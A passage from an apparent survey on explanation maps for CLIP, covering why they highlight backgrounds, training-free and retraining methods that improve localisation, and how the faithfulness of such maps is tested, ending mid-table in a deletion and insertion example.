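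In Jiang and colleagues' tests, moving the high norms out of the image's patch tokens raised the IoU of OpenCLIP's attention maps on ImageNet photographs from 34.7% to 40.0%, though pixel accuracy fell from 76.0% to 74.2%. When the patch tokens themselves were used to find the main object in VOC 2007 images without any text, the success rate rose only from 30.8% to 30.9%, whereas DINOv2's rose from 32.2% to 53.8%. One proposed reason is that OpenCLIP's value-projection matrix already filters out most of what is unusual about the high-norm tokens.

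Ma and colleagues compared the two interventions on segmentation by matching patch tokens from OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 with category names. On VOC 2012, the unmodified model had an IoU of 33.4%. Moving the high norms to an extra token raised it to 35.1%, while blocking the patches' attention to the class token instead raised it to 40.5%. Blocking helped more even though it barely reduced the norms of the high-norm tokens. This suggests that global information does more damage in CLIP by spreading into ordinary patches than by collecting in a few high-norm ones.

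### Which causes fit which failure

The relevance maps of CLIP's ResNets are as strongly reversed as those of its vision transformers, even though the ResNets' only transformer component is the attention layer that does the pooling, with no feed-forward network after it. Feed-forward networks and high-norm tokens therefore cannot be the general cause of the reversal, though they may worsen it in a transformer.

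The remaining explanations are the pooling and the query-key attention, and interventions support both. Switching to max pooling reversed the sign of the contrast, and so did switching to value-based attention. In a ResNet the two explanations are hardly separate, since the attention layer does the pooling. Li and colleagues raised the contrast for ResNet-50 on VOC 2012 from −27.9% to 44.6% by changing this layer and subtracting the part common to all texts. Neither of the group's papers varied pooling and attention in the same experiment, so how much each contributes is unknown.

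The shared component of the texts and the high-norm tokens may be the same explanation for the bright spots. A token that is almost the same in every image and no longer describes its patch would have a similar value for any text, including an empty one. Comparing the positions of the spots with the token norms would settle this for similarity maps, but the 2023 paper did not examine norms.

### Maps that may be right about the background

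All these accounts treat a bright background as an error. In 2022, Li and colleagues called the maps erroneous because they go "against human understanding", but did not test whether the matching score depended on the background. The score may well depend on it in some images, and if water raises the score for "a bird", a map that highlights the water is correct.

The raw similarity map of a vision transformer can't show whether CLIP's score depends on the water, because the map uses final patch tokens that CLIP discards. The successful corrections can't show this either. Value-based attention runs on a separate path used only to draw the map, and CLIP computes the score as before. The same score can therefore come with a map that highlights the water or one that highlights the bird. The experiment identifies only what makes the map favour the water.

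Experiments on high-norm tokens do change the model's own computation, and they show that some of the apparent noise in the maps reflects tokens that affect the model's output. When Jiang and colleagues set the responsible neurons to zero instead of moving their activity elsewhere, OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet dropped by about 20%. Lu and colleagues replaced the sinks with neighbouring tokens only in CLIP's final layers. The share of COCO captions for which CLIP ranked the right image first rose from 35.3% to 37.5%, so the sinks had been making its scores less accurate. An attention map with a bright spot on an empty patch of sky can thus accurately show where the class token attended, even though the token at that position no longer describes the sky.

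## Improving localisation without retraining

CLIP's patch tokens carry information about where an object is, even though the plain similarity map tends to highlight the background instead of the object. Several groups have therefore tried to draw better maps from the same trained model. These methods are usually called "training-free" because they leave CLIP's learned weights unchanged. Most of them recompute the last layer, or run extra computations beside the model, only to draw the map, so CLIP's matching score stays the same.

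### Reversing the map

The simplest method is Reversed CLIP (RCLIP), which Li and colleagues tried in 2022 and which replaces $m$ with $1-m$. In Li and colleagues' 2023 comparison, it raised the IoU for ViT-B/16 on PASCAL VOC 2012 from 17.4% to 37.4%. It did better than Grad-CAM (17.9%) and two methods that combine attention weights with signals propagated back from the score (30.6% and 31.7%).

Reversal works because the maps are wrong in a consistent way. The method does not detect whether a map is reversed, so it spoils any map that was already correct. It is also unsuitable for segmentation, because reversing the similarities for every category would assign each patch to the category it resembles least.

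### MaskCLIP: reading the value vectors

Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021), in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, started from the way CLIP forms the image vector. In CLIP's ResNets, the pooling layer takes a weighted average of the value vectors $v_i$ and passes it through a linear output projection $\mathcal F$. Projecting first and averaging afterwards gives the same result:

$$\mathcal F\Big(\sum_i a_i v_i\Big)=\sum_i a_i\,\mathcal F(v_i)$$

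The image vector is thus a weighted average of vectors that each belong to one location, and CLIP could compare any of them with a text. (The equation is for a single attention head. With several heads, each has its own weights for its part of the value vector.)

The resulting method, MaskCLIP, skips the averaging and compares each $\mathcal F(v_i)$ with the text directly. In a vision transformer, it makes the same change to the last layer and keeps that layer's residual connection.

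When Zhou and colleagues tested MaskCLIP on segmentation, mean IoU on PASCAL Context rose from 9.0% to 21.7% with ViT-B/16 and from 8.3% to 18.5% with ResNet-50. Two refinements raised the ViT-B/16 result to 25.5%. One smooths predictions across patches with similar keys, and the other drops any category whose confidence stays below 0.5 everywhere in the image.

MaskCLIP's map leaves out the weights $a_i$. Suppose a bird patch has a similarity of 0.30 with "a bird" and a weight of 0.1, while a water patch has a similarity of 0.20 and a weight of 0.9. The map is brighter on the bird, but the bird patch contributes 0.03 to the weighted sum and the water patch contributes 0.18.

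### CLIP Surgery

The method that Li and colleagues built on their 2023 diagnosis, CLIP Surgery, makes three changes. First, it uses value-based attention, which makes each patch draw mainly on similar patches:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(VV^{\top})\,V$$

(The formula leaves out a scaling factor.) MaskCLIP is the extreme case, in which each patch attends only to itself.

Second, CLIP Surgery does this in several layers, on a separate path. If a layer passed its altered output on to the next one, the later layers would receive tokens unlike those they had learned to process. The original path therefore runs as before, and the new path only collects results from it. With $x_i$ for the original tokens entering layer $i$, the new path starts at layer $d$ and ends with

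$$\hat x = x_d+\sum_{i\ge d}\mathrm{Attention}_{VV}(x_i)$$

The sum contains no feed-forward networks. Li and colleagues set $d$ to 7, but the score contrast on COCO varied by only 0.42 percentage points for values of $d$ between 1 and 10.

The third change removes what the maps for different texts have in common. For each patch, CLIP Surgery takes the average similarity with all the texts in the list and subtracts it from the similarity with each one. Here is an invented example with three texts and three patches:

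| Patch | "bird" | "water" | "car" | Average | "bird" after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Water | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.21 | −0.02 |
| Empty sky | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

Before the subtraction, the sky patch is the brightest in the map for "bird", even though it is about equally bright for every text. After the subtraction, the bird patch is the brightest.

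The actual method uses a weighted average, in which texts that match the whole image better count slightly more. A text with a matching score 0.1 higher gets about 1.2 times the weight. When there is only one text, the method subtracts the similarity with an empty text instead.

The map for "bird" therefore depends on which other texts are in the list. Adding "duck", with a similarity of 0.27 on the bird patch, would lower that patch's value for "bird" from 0.06 to about 0.05. The matching score between the image and "bird" would not change.

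With all three changes, ViT-B/16 reached an IoU of 55.8% and a score contrast of 41.6% on VOC 2012. The IoU was 53.9% for ResNet-50 and 54.5% for the larger ViT-L/14, so the method also works with quite different encoders. On COCO, which has more objects per image, ViT-B/16 reached 35.2%.

Li and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately, with ViT-B/16 on PASCAL Context:

| Version | Score contrast |
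|---|---|
| Original CLIP | −16.7% |
| Value-value attention in the last layer only | 29.1% |
| Value-value attention in several layers, without a second path | −7.7% |
| Second path with attention and feed-forward networks | 32.3% |
| Second path with feed-forward networks only | −4.3% |
| Second path with attention only (full method) | 34.3% |

Changing the last layer alone accounts for about 46 of the 51 points gained. The second path is essential if the change extends to several layers, but it adds only two to five points over the one-layer version. This gain is given as a range because the method reaches 34.3% with the subtraction step and 31.2% without it, and the paper does not specify whether the one-layer version's 29.1% includes that step.

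### Attention between similar patches

Bousselham, Petersen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Grounding Everything* that attention weights need not come from value vectors. Comparing queries with queries, or keys with keys, gave slightly better results on PASCAL VOC, with an IoU of 43.8% for queries and 43.9% for keys, against 41.9% for values.

They explain this as clustering. When every token becomes an average weighted towards the tokens it resembles, tokens that were already alike move closer together. Repeating this step makes the clusters larger. In a simulation with 20 random vectors, more repetitions and softer weights both led to fewer, larger clusters.

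GEM keeps the second path of CLIP Surgery and combines all three kinds of attention. It first scales the vectors to length one, because a very long vector would otherwise attract tokens that do not resemble it. It also sets the sharpness of the softmax from the average length of the tokens, so nobody has to tune it for each dataset. On VOC this gave 45.1%. Repeating the attention step once raised the score to 45.5%, and repeating it twice raised it to 46.2%, but a third repetition lowered it.

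GEM scored 46.2% on a segmentation test, and Bousselham and colleagues measured 41.2% for CLIP Surgery on the same test. CLIP Surgery's higher score of 55.8% comes from the map test, which is easier than segmentation.

They also ran a test on OpenImages V7 that was closer to the one used by Li and colleagues. In this dataset, annotators have marked individual points as inside or outside an object. The test covers 5,827 categories and scores only those present in each image. Plain CLIP reached 27.6%, MaskCLIP 42.0%, CLIP Surgery 47.8% and GEM 50.9%. OVSeg, which was trained for segmentation on a much smaller vocabulary, reached only 22.5%. Some of GEM's mistakes seem to come from the wording of the text. For "Human body", for example, it highlighted both a person and the body of a car.

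Wang, Mei and Yuille (2023), in *SCLIP*, changed only the last layer. They had noticed that CLIP often recognises what is in a picture but swaps the places. In a photograph of flamingos, it labelled the birds as water and the water as flamingo. Their method adds a query-query and a key-key attention map:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QQ^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)+\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{KK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

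Averaged over eight segmentation tests, the IoU rose from 14.1% to 38.2%. On VOC 2012 it reached 59.1%.

In the paper's experiments, replacing CLIP's query and key matrices with a single random matrix still gave 57.1% on VOC 2012, and comparing the tokens directly, with no matrix, gave 57.5%. The improvement therefore depends very little on what CLIP learned about where to attend, and almost any measure of similarity between tokens produces it.

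Wang and colleagues' results also help to settle whether CLIP's last layer harms localisation by mixing patches at all or by mixing the wrong ones. On the same test, plain CLIP scored 18.8%, MaskCLIP, which doesn't mix patches, scored 43.4%, and CLIP with its original attention restricted to a window three patches wide scored 42.9%. Preventing most of the mixing thus produces more than half of SCLIP's gain, and averaging over similar patches appears to produce the rest.

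### Leaving out the rest of the last layer

All these methods change the attention, but the final patch tokens also include the layer's input and the output of its feed-forward network. *ClearCLIP* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) separated these parts in the last layer of ViT-B/16. On COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO that also labels surroundings such as grass, the attention output alone had an IoU of 11.6%. The layer's input alone scored close to zero, and the sum of the two scored 4.4%.

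The input harms localisation because a few of its values are extremely large and in the same positions in most patches. Vectors that share a few huge values point in nearly the same direction, so cosine similarity barely distinguishes one patch from another. DINO, the image encoder trained without text, does not have this problem.

ClearCLIP therefore keeps only the attention result, computed with query-query attention. The averages over five datasets show how much each change contributes:

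| Last layer of ViT-B/16 | Original attention | Query-query attention |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 12.6% | 27.3% |
| Attention result only | 27.6% | 37.5% |

Removing the other parts of the layer helped as much as replacing the attention. This complicates Li and colleagues' explanation that the main fault is links between dissimilar patches, since the original attention gives much better results once the layer's input no longer outweighs it.

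It also suggests another reason for SCLIP's success. Adding two attention maps roughly doubles the attention result while the layer's input stays the same, so the input matters less. In ViT-L/14, where the input is much larger, doubling is not enough. With that encoder, SCLIP averaged 23.6% and ClearCLIP 34.5%.

In one experiment in *Pay Attention to Your Neighbours*, Hajimiri, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2024) made the same cut but kept the original attention. The average over eight tests rose from 13.6% to 29.7%. On VOC 2012 without a background category, this version reached 81.4%, higher than the 79.7% of their full method, NACLIP. With background as a category, it reached only 37.5%, against 58.9% for NACLIP.

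PASCAL VOC images contain 1.5 categories on average. If a test ignores the background, a method can score well by labelling the whole image as its main object. The original attention probably does something like this. Tests that include the background are better evidence of localisation.

NACLIP itself uses key-key attention and adds a bonus for nearby patches. Patch $i$ attends to patch $j$, at a distance of $r_{ij}$ patches, with the weight

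$$\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{k_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}+e^{-r_{ij}^2/2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With $\sigma=5$, the bonus multiplies the patch's own weight by 2.7 before normalisation, the weight of a patch five steps away by 1.8, and the weight of a patch ten steps away by 1.1. The bonus is the same for every image.

Hajimiri and colleagues tested this bonus without comparing keys, and left the rest of the layer in place. The average rose from 13.6% to 25.9%, slightly above the 25.4% reached with key-key attention alone. In this setup, each patch averages the value vectors over a large part of the image, giving somewhat more weight to nearby patches. A good part of the improvement in these tests can therefore come from smoothing, which works because neighbouring patches in photographs usually show the same thing, regardless of what CLIP has learned.

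### Comparing the methods

The table gives segmentation results for ViT-B/16. The VOC 2012 results include the background, and ADE20K is a dataset of scenes with 150 categories. The ClearCLIP figures come from its own paper, and the others come from the comparison by Hajimiri and colleagues.

| Method | VOC 2012 | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 18.6% | 3.2% |
| MaskCLIP | 43.4% | 11.9% |
| CLIP Surgery | 41.2% | 12.9% |
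| GEM | 46.2% | 15.7% |
| SCLIP | 59.1% | 16.1% |
| ClearCLIP | 51.8% | 16.7% |
| NACLIP | 58.9% | 17.4% |

All six methods are far better than plain CLIP, but their ranking is less certain. SCLIP's 59.1% depends partly on rewording the category names. When Lan and colleagues ran SCLIP in their own set-up without the rewording, it scored 51.4% on VOC 2012, just below ClearCLIP. SCLIP's score also depends on image size, rising 1.3 points on the same dataset when Wang and colleagues enlarged the images from 336 to 448 pixels on the shorter side.

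*ResCLIP* (2024) later extended SCLIP, ClearCLIP and NACLIP, and improved all three. In one case, with OpenCLIP on VOC 2012 without background, IoU rose from 66.6% to 71.8%. *VideoGEM* (2025) applies GEM to locating actions in videos, and gives the layers different weights.

### Adding registers at test time

Jiang and colleagues (2025) moved the high norms into an extra token, a "test-time register" that starts out filled with zeros. This also requires no training, but it does change the model's own computation.

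The resulting attention maps from OpenCLIP had a higher average precision on ImageNet photographs (82.1% against 79.2%) and a higher IoU. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3% for ViT-B/16, so the change does not noticeably harm the model. However, like all plain attention maps, these do not depend on the text.

When Ma and colleagues matched patch tokens with category names, registers helped much less than blocking the patches' attention to the class token.

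### What the maps share with the matching score

Each of these maps combines quantities that CLIP uses to compute its score with quantities that it does not use. The table lists these quantities for vision transformers. All the maps except the last also use the text vector, which CLIP uses in the score too.

| Map | Also enters the score | Enters only the map |
|---|---|---|
| RCLIP | No image quantity directly | Final patch tokens, reversed |
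| MaskCLIP | Value vectors of the last layer | The layer's input, added at each patch |
| CLIP Surgery | Value vectors from layer 7 onwards | Value-value weights, the path around the feed-forward networks, similarities with other texts |
| GEM | Value vectors of several layers | Weights from comparing queries, keys and values with themselves, the separate path |
| SCLIP | Value vectors of the last layer | Query-query and key-key weights, the rest of the last layer at each patch |
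| ClearCLIP | Value vectors of the last layer | Query-query weights |
| NACLIP | Value vectors of the last layer | Key-key weights, the bonus for nearby patches |
| Test-time registers | Attention weights of the class token, in the altered model | Averaging over the heads |

ClearCLIP and NACLIP leave the layer's input and the feed-forward output out of the discarded patch tokens. The remaining part combines value vectors that the score uses with weights that it does not use.

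None of the text-specific maps in the table includes the class token's attention weights. The attention map with registers does, but it leaves out the value vectors and the text, so it can't show whether a patch that received a lot of attention raised or lowered the score.

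## Improving localisation by further training

Training can improve a relevance map either by adding parts beside CLIP that only draw the map or by changing the encoder itself. With the encoder unchanged, the matching score stays the same and the map still has to explain the original model, whereas a map made after changing the encoder comes from a new model.

### New projections on a frozen encoder

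Li and colleagues took the first route in 2022 with ECLIP. It combines max pooling, which had stopped their maps from favouring the background, with guidance from DINO's attention. With $A_i$ for DINO's attention to patch $i$, and $p_{i,c}$ for number $c$ of CLIP's final patch token, it computes

$$z_c=\max_i\,A_i\,p_{i,c}$$

Two new projection matrices turn $z$ and the output of the text encoder into vectors that can be compared. CLIP's usual contrastive loss trains these matrices on three million captioned images, while the rest of the model stays frozen. To draw a map, ECLIP projects each patch token and the text with the new matrices and computes the cosine similarity between them. It uses DINO only during training.

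With ViT-B/16, ECLIP raised IoU on VOC 2012 from 17.5% to 45.2%. Max pooling without DINO reached 35.5%, slightly less than the 36.3% from reversing CLIP's map. The advantage over reversal therefore came from DINO's information about where objects are. On COCO, the reversed map did better than ECLIP (24.8% against 23.4%).

CLIP still computes its score with the old matrices. Zhao and colleagues argue that learning more "black-box parameters" with extra data makes the explanation less interpretable. The pooling experiments support this objection. The frozen model and its scores stayed the same, but the maps favoured the background or the object depending on how Li and colleagues trained the extra matrices.

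*T-REN* (2026) also leaves its encoder frozen and trains a small module that gathers patch features into region tokens and aligns them with text. These tokens may be very useful for finding objects, but the encoder's original image-text score does not depend on them.

### Matching regions with phrases

The other methods change the encoder. One approach trains it on pairs of image regions and texts, which CLIP's training data lack. *RegionCLIP* (2021) uses CLIP to create these pairs by matching image regions with captions made from a template, then trains a model to align the regions with their captions.

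Later work made the pairs more detailed. *FG-CLIP* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 12 million images with 40 million boxes, each with its own caption. *PowerCLIP* (Kawamura, Inoue and colleagues, 2026) aligned combinations of regions with the phrases in a caption's grammatical structure, because a phrase such as "a dog beside a car" describes more than one region.

Grad-ECLIP's relevance maps can supply the regions in place of boxes. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) developed this idea into a method called SFF-CLIP in *Fine-grained CLIP fine-tuning with self-annotated region alignment*. A language tool first extracts up to five nouns from each caption, with their adjectives, such as "black car". Grad-ECLIP then produces a relevance map for each phrase, and SFF-CLIP uses the map to weight and sum the last layer's value vectors into one vector for the region.

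The loss compares every region vector $t$ with every phrase $u$ in the batch. With $s_{tu}$ for their cosine similarity, it is

$$-\sum_t w_t\Big[(1-s_{tt})^2\log s_{tt}+\sum_{u\neq t}s_{tu}^2\log(1-s_{tu})\Big]$$

The first term brings a region closer to its own phrase, and the second moves it away from the other phrases. The squared factors reduce the influence of pairs that the model already handles well. The weight $w_t$ is the highest value on the phrase's map, which tends to be low when the picture doesn't show the thing named. In a caption about beer and bananas for dinner on Tuesday, for example, "bananas" gets a weight of 0.21 and "Tuesday" 0.02. Without these weights, training made the model worse at recognising regions.

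SFF-CLIP also keeps a form of CLIP's loss for whole images and captions. The researchers trained it on COCO photographs, starting from EVA-CLIP, an openly available CLIP-style model. They retrained several earlier methods from the same starting point, along with a control that continued whole-image training on the same data. The table shows how often ViT-B/16 correctly named the object in a marked COCO box, and how often it ranked the right photograph first for a caption from Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs.

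| Model | Training signal | Naming boxes | Finding images |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-CLIP | None added | 41.4% | 73.6% |
| Control | Whole images and captions | 44.7% | 76.9% |
| RegionCLIP | Regions and template captions | 59.4% | 70.1% |
| CLIPSelf | The model's own vectors for image crops | 60.9% | 52.3% |
| SFF-CLIP | Map-weighted regions and phrases | 62.2% | 77.4% |

The control gained only 3.3 points on the boxes, so more training on COCO accounts for only part of the gain from SFF-CLIP. The gain carried over to ADE20K, where SFF-CLIP raised accuracy on boxes from 18.6% to 29.4%, compared with 20.1% for the control.

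This success does not show that Grad-ECLIP's maps are faithful, because much cruder maps also work. In an earlier version of the experiment, the same group used three million captioned images from another dataset and compared several kinds of map. Accuracy on COCO boxes was 42.9% with whole-image training alone, 54.2% with Grad-CAM's maps and 57.3% with Grad-ECLIP's. Grad-CAM's maps thus produced more than three quarters of the gain that Grad-ECLIP's did, although Grad-CAM's maps of OpenAI's CLIP tend to favour the background.

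The method is also somewhat circular. If a map of the original model wrongly highlights the water for "bird", training brings the water's value vectors closer to "bird". A later map may then highlight the water more strongly, but this agreement would not be evidence that the first map was right.

### DeCLIP: two teachers for the last layer

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. CLIPSelf uses CLIP as both student and teacher. CLIP usually recognises an object better from a separate crop than from the patch tokens in that part of the full image, so CLIPSelf trains the patch tokens to match CLIP's output for the crop. However, this training does little to make the patch tokens follow an object's outline.

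DeCLIP, by Wang and colleagues, adds a second teacher with better spatial structure, such as DINOv2 or the Segment Anything Model. Training one set of vectors on both tasks caused a conflict. With Segment Anything as the second teacher, IoU on PASCAL Context rose from 29.4% to 32.4%, but accuracy at naming objects in COCO regions fell from 69.5% to 65.6%. DeCLIP therefore separates the two tasks within the last layer:

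1. The student processes the whole image. It reads its last layer as ClearCLIP does, keeping only the result of query-query attention. The queries are the "context" features, and the attention output gives the "content" features.
2. The image is also divided into $k$ crops. The original CLIP processes each crop separately and produces a class-token vector $g_i$. The student averages its content features over the same area to get $f_i$.
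3. The second teacher processes the whole image. For every pair of patches, DeCLIP compares the cosine similarity of the teacher's features with that of the student's context features.

The total loss is

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(1-\cos(f_i,g_i)\big)+\lambda\,L_{\text{context}}$$

where $L_{\text{context}}$ measures the differences found in the third step. Wang and colleagues found that $\lambda=0.25$ gave a good balance. With the tasks separated, both results improved, to 75.0% for naming regions and 35.3% for segmentation.

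The final version starts from EVA-CLIP and uses DINOv2 as the second teacher. Its average IoU over eight segmentation tests is 41.9%, compared with 18.9% for EVA-CLIP. This 23-point gain comes from both the training and a different way of reading the last layer. Without any training, ClearCLIP's changes to the last layer raise EVA-CLIP's average to 34.7%, which accounts for about two thirds of the gain.

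Training may add even less when the starting model is OpenAI's CLIP. With that model, DeCLIP reached 36.2% on PASCAL Context and 18.6% on ADE20K, while ClearCLIP's published results without further training are 35.9% and 16.7%. The set-ups may differ slightly, so the 0.3-point difference on PASCAL Context means little.

Neither part of DeCLIP's loss uses a caption or the student's own class token. The fine-tuning changes all 12 layers, so it also changes the matching score, but nothing in the loss keeps that score accurate. This can make matching worse. CLIPSelf, which learns from crops in a similar way, became much better at naming boxes but much worse at finding the right photograph, as the earlier table shows.

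### Local losses during pre-training

Developers of newer encoders train the patch tokens from the beginning, or at least before release. Tschannen and colleagues trained SigLIP 2 on a collection of 10 billion images, with a text decoder attached to its final patch tokens. They trained the decoder to predict captions, the coordinates of a box from a description of its contents, and a description from the coordinates. An automatic detector supplied the boxes. The released model does not include the decoder.

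The last 20% of training adds two losses that use no text. In the first, the encoder receives a small part of the image and is trained to match a teacher's vector for the whole image. The teacher is a copy of the encoder whose weights are a running average of the encoder's earlier weights. In the second, half of the patches are hidden, and the encoder is trained to reproduce the teacher's features at those positions.

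Meta's Perception Encoder, also from 2025, shows that large-scale training on whole images is not enough by itself for good localisation. *TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the encoder's core version matches images and texts well but does worse on tasks that need local detail. With a simple classifier trained on its patch tokens, the core version reaches an IoU of 41.5% on ADE20K, compared with 49.3% for a version adapted to spatial tasks.

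Cao and colleagues found a weakness in the usual loss for hidden patches. It checks the encoder's output only where patches are hidden. The tokens of visible patches can take any form that helps to reconstruct the hidden ones, and don't have to describe their own squares. Their replacement, iBOT++, applies the loss to every patch:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_t(f_t(I)_i)^{\top}\log h_s(f_s(I_{\text{mask}})_i)$$

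Here $f_s$ and $f_t$ are the student and teacher encoders, and $h_s$ and $h_t$ are small networks that turn each patch token into a set of probabilities. The older iBOT loss has the same formula but sums only over the hidden patches.

The researchers tested both losses on a plain CLIP model with a large vision transformer, trained on their set of 116 million images. They measured segmentation on PASCAL Context by matching image patches with category names. They also measured how often the model ranked the right COCO photograph first for a caption.

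| Training | Segmentation IoU | Finding images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 4.3% | 33.2% |
| CLIP with iBOT | 8.0% | 37.5% |
| CLIP with iBOT++ | 22.9% | 40.6% |

Localisation can therefore improve without making the matching score less accurate. The large version of the complete model, TIPSv2, reached 44.4% on VOC 2012, compared with 26.8% for a SigLIP 2 model of roughly similar size.

The same paper describes two related models with very different maps. The largest model in the previous TIPS family had an IoU of 2.6% on ADE20K, while a smaller model distilled from it reached 20.8%. In a further experiment, a student that started from random weights greatly outperformed a teacher of the same size, but a student that started from the teacher's weights did not. A well-localised map of the student would be a poor guide to the teacher's patch tokens, even though the student had learned to reproduce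 them.

### Has the model changed, or only its map?

A map from a retrained model can at best explain that model. SFF-CLIP and DeCLIP have different weights from the original CLIP, so their maps can't show why the original gave a photograph a high score. Someone who uses a retrained model instead needs to know whether it relies more on the object than the original did.

Better localisation after further training doesn't show that the model now relies more on the object, because the original CLIP may already have relied on it. Liu and colleagues found that the patches' contributions to CLIP's class token are much better localised than the final patch tokens. Training the patch tokens may therefore bring them closer to those contributions without changing which parts of the image determine the score. But it may also change the score, because the patch tokens and the class token share nearly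 all their layers.

The link is closer in models that build the image vector directly from the final patch tokens. The encoder in *ALPS* (2026), which trains with a patch-level loss as well as captions, projects each token $z_i$ with a matrix $W$, averages the results and scales the average to length one. For a text vector $t$ of length one, the matching score is then

$$\frac{1}{N\|\bar z\|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wz_i)\cdot t,\qquad \bar z=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}Wz_i$$

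A map of the terms in this sum divides the score exactly among the tokens, which a map of cosine similarities doesn't do because it rescales each token separately. Even the exact map can't be read as a map of pixels, because earlier layers may have mixed information from the water into the bird's tokens.

Finding out whether training has changed what a model uses would require hiding parts of the image and comparing how much the score drops before and after training. For example, hiding the bird might lower the original model's score for "a bird" by 0.02, and hiding the water might lower it by 0.06. If the two numbers are reversed after training, the model has come to rely more on the bird. If they stay the same while the explanation map moves from the water to the bird, training has changed the map but not how the model uses the image.

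The hidden areas should come from annotations, since areas chosen with each model's own map would differ between the models. The comparison also needs a control like the one in the SFF-CLIP study, because further training on any photographs could change the score. One model may spread its scores more widely than another, so the relative effects of hiding the bird and the water are more informative than the raw differences.

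The main experiments on SFF-CLIP, DeCLIP and TIPSv2 do not include this comparison. They measure how well the models name regions, detect objects, segment images or, in some cases, match whole images with captions. SFF-CLIP improved localisation much more than matching. It named 17.5 percentage points more of the COCO boxes correctly than the control did, but found the right photograph only 0.5 points more often. Such a small difference in matching would be expected if both models based their scores on the same parts of the image, but two models can also be equally accurate while relying on different parts.

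## What faithfulness means and how it is tested

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation shows what a model's output depends on, so the same explanation can be faithful to one model but not to another. Suppose two CLIP models give a photograph the same score, one because of the bird in it and the other because of the water. A map that highlights only the bird is faithful only to the first model. Most tests of faithfulness build on the idea of hiding part of the image, such as the bird or the water, and measuring how far the score drops.

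### Three working assumptions

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They were writing about language models, but the definition applies equally well to maps. The difficulty is that nobody has a record of this reasoning to compare an explanation with, so researchers test for properties that they expect a faithful explanation to have. Jacovi and Goldberg trace these tests to three assumptions:

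- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The explanations should then be similar too.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest. A heat map with one value per patch takes this for granted.

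They describe these as assumptions that other researchers make, and do not endorse them all. The assumption about identical predictions is unsafe on any limited set of images, because models that rely on different things can still make the same predictions on that set.

The assumption is more useful when two models must agree on every possible image. For example, CLIP discards its final patch tokens, so a copy of CLIP that randomised them would produce the same matching scores, but its plain similarity map would be noise. The map is therefore unfaithful by this standard.

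Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so there will always be some input on which the two diverge, and a single counterexample proves little. They suggest asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input.

### Plausible, correct and useful explanations

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may trust the prediction for reasons the model did not use. People can't detect this by looking at the explanation, because they would have to know already how the model worked, and then they would not need an explanation.

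For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human labels from tests of faithfulness, which rules out localisation scores. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, note that if a classifier relies on the road to recognise a car, comparing a map with a box around the car penalises the map for correctly showing that reliance. Zhao and colleagues also state that the localisation scores of their method, Grad-ECLIP, do not necessarily indicate faithfulness.

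An explanation can be faithful even when the model is wrong. In one of Petsiuk and colleagues' examples, a classifier identified a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the saliency map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep. If the map is faithful, the black sheep led the classifier to make that mistake.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with its predictions.

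Zhao and colleagues tested whether Grad-ECLIP's maps help people predict how CLIP scores captions. The 34 participants saw an image with two captions and predicted which caption CLIP would score higher. They did this for five images without maps and then for five other images with maps. Accuracy rose from 67.6% to 80.0%, or from an average of 3.4 to 4.0 correct answers out of five. The reported p-value of 0.032 corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.065.

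The condition without maps always came first, so some or all of the improvement may be due to practice. Participants also saw examples with CLIP's actual scores before each round, so they had seen more of these examples by the second round. The researchers rotated the images between the two conditions, so easier images are unlikely to explain the difference. However, no group did a second round without maps or saw maps from another method. If the map for the higher-scoring caption tends to have more bright areas, people could choose correctly from the overall brightness, even if the bright areas were in the wrong places.

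### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced tests named deletion and insertion to avoid relying on human annotation. Deletion removes parts of the image from most to least important according to the map, and records the model's output after each step. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the parts in the same order. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion.

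With $y_n^{\text{del}}$ and $y_n^{\text{ins}}$ for the outputs after $n$ of $N$ steps, the scores are

$$\text{Deletion}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}y_n^{\text{del}},\qquad \text{Insertion}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}y_n^{\text{ins}}$$

$$\text{IMD}=\text{Insertion}-\text{Deletion}$$

Lower is better for deletion, and higher is better for insertion and IMD (insertion minus deletion).

The picture of a bird on a lake, with its two maps P and Q, shows how this works. Suppose that the matching score for "a bird" is

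$$S=0.10+0.03\,B_1+0.01\,B_2+0.08\,W_1+0.06\,W_2$$

where each letter is 1 if that patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The two sky patches have no effect. This imaginary model relies mostly on the water. Map P ranks the bird patches first, and map Q ranks the water patches first.

| Patches removed or added | P, deletion | P, insertion | Q, deletion | Q, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
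| 2 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
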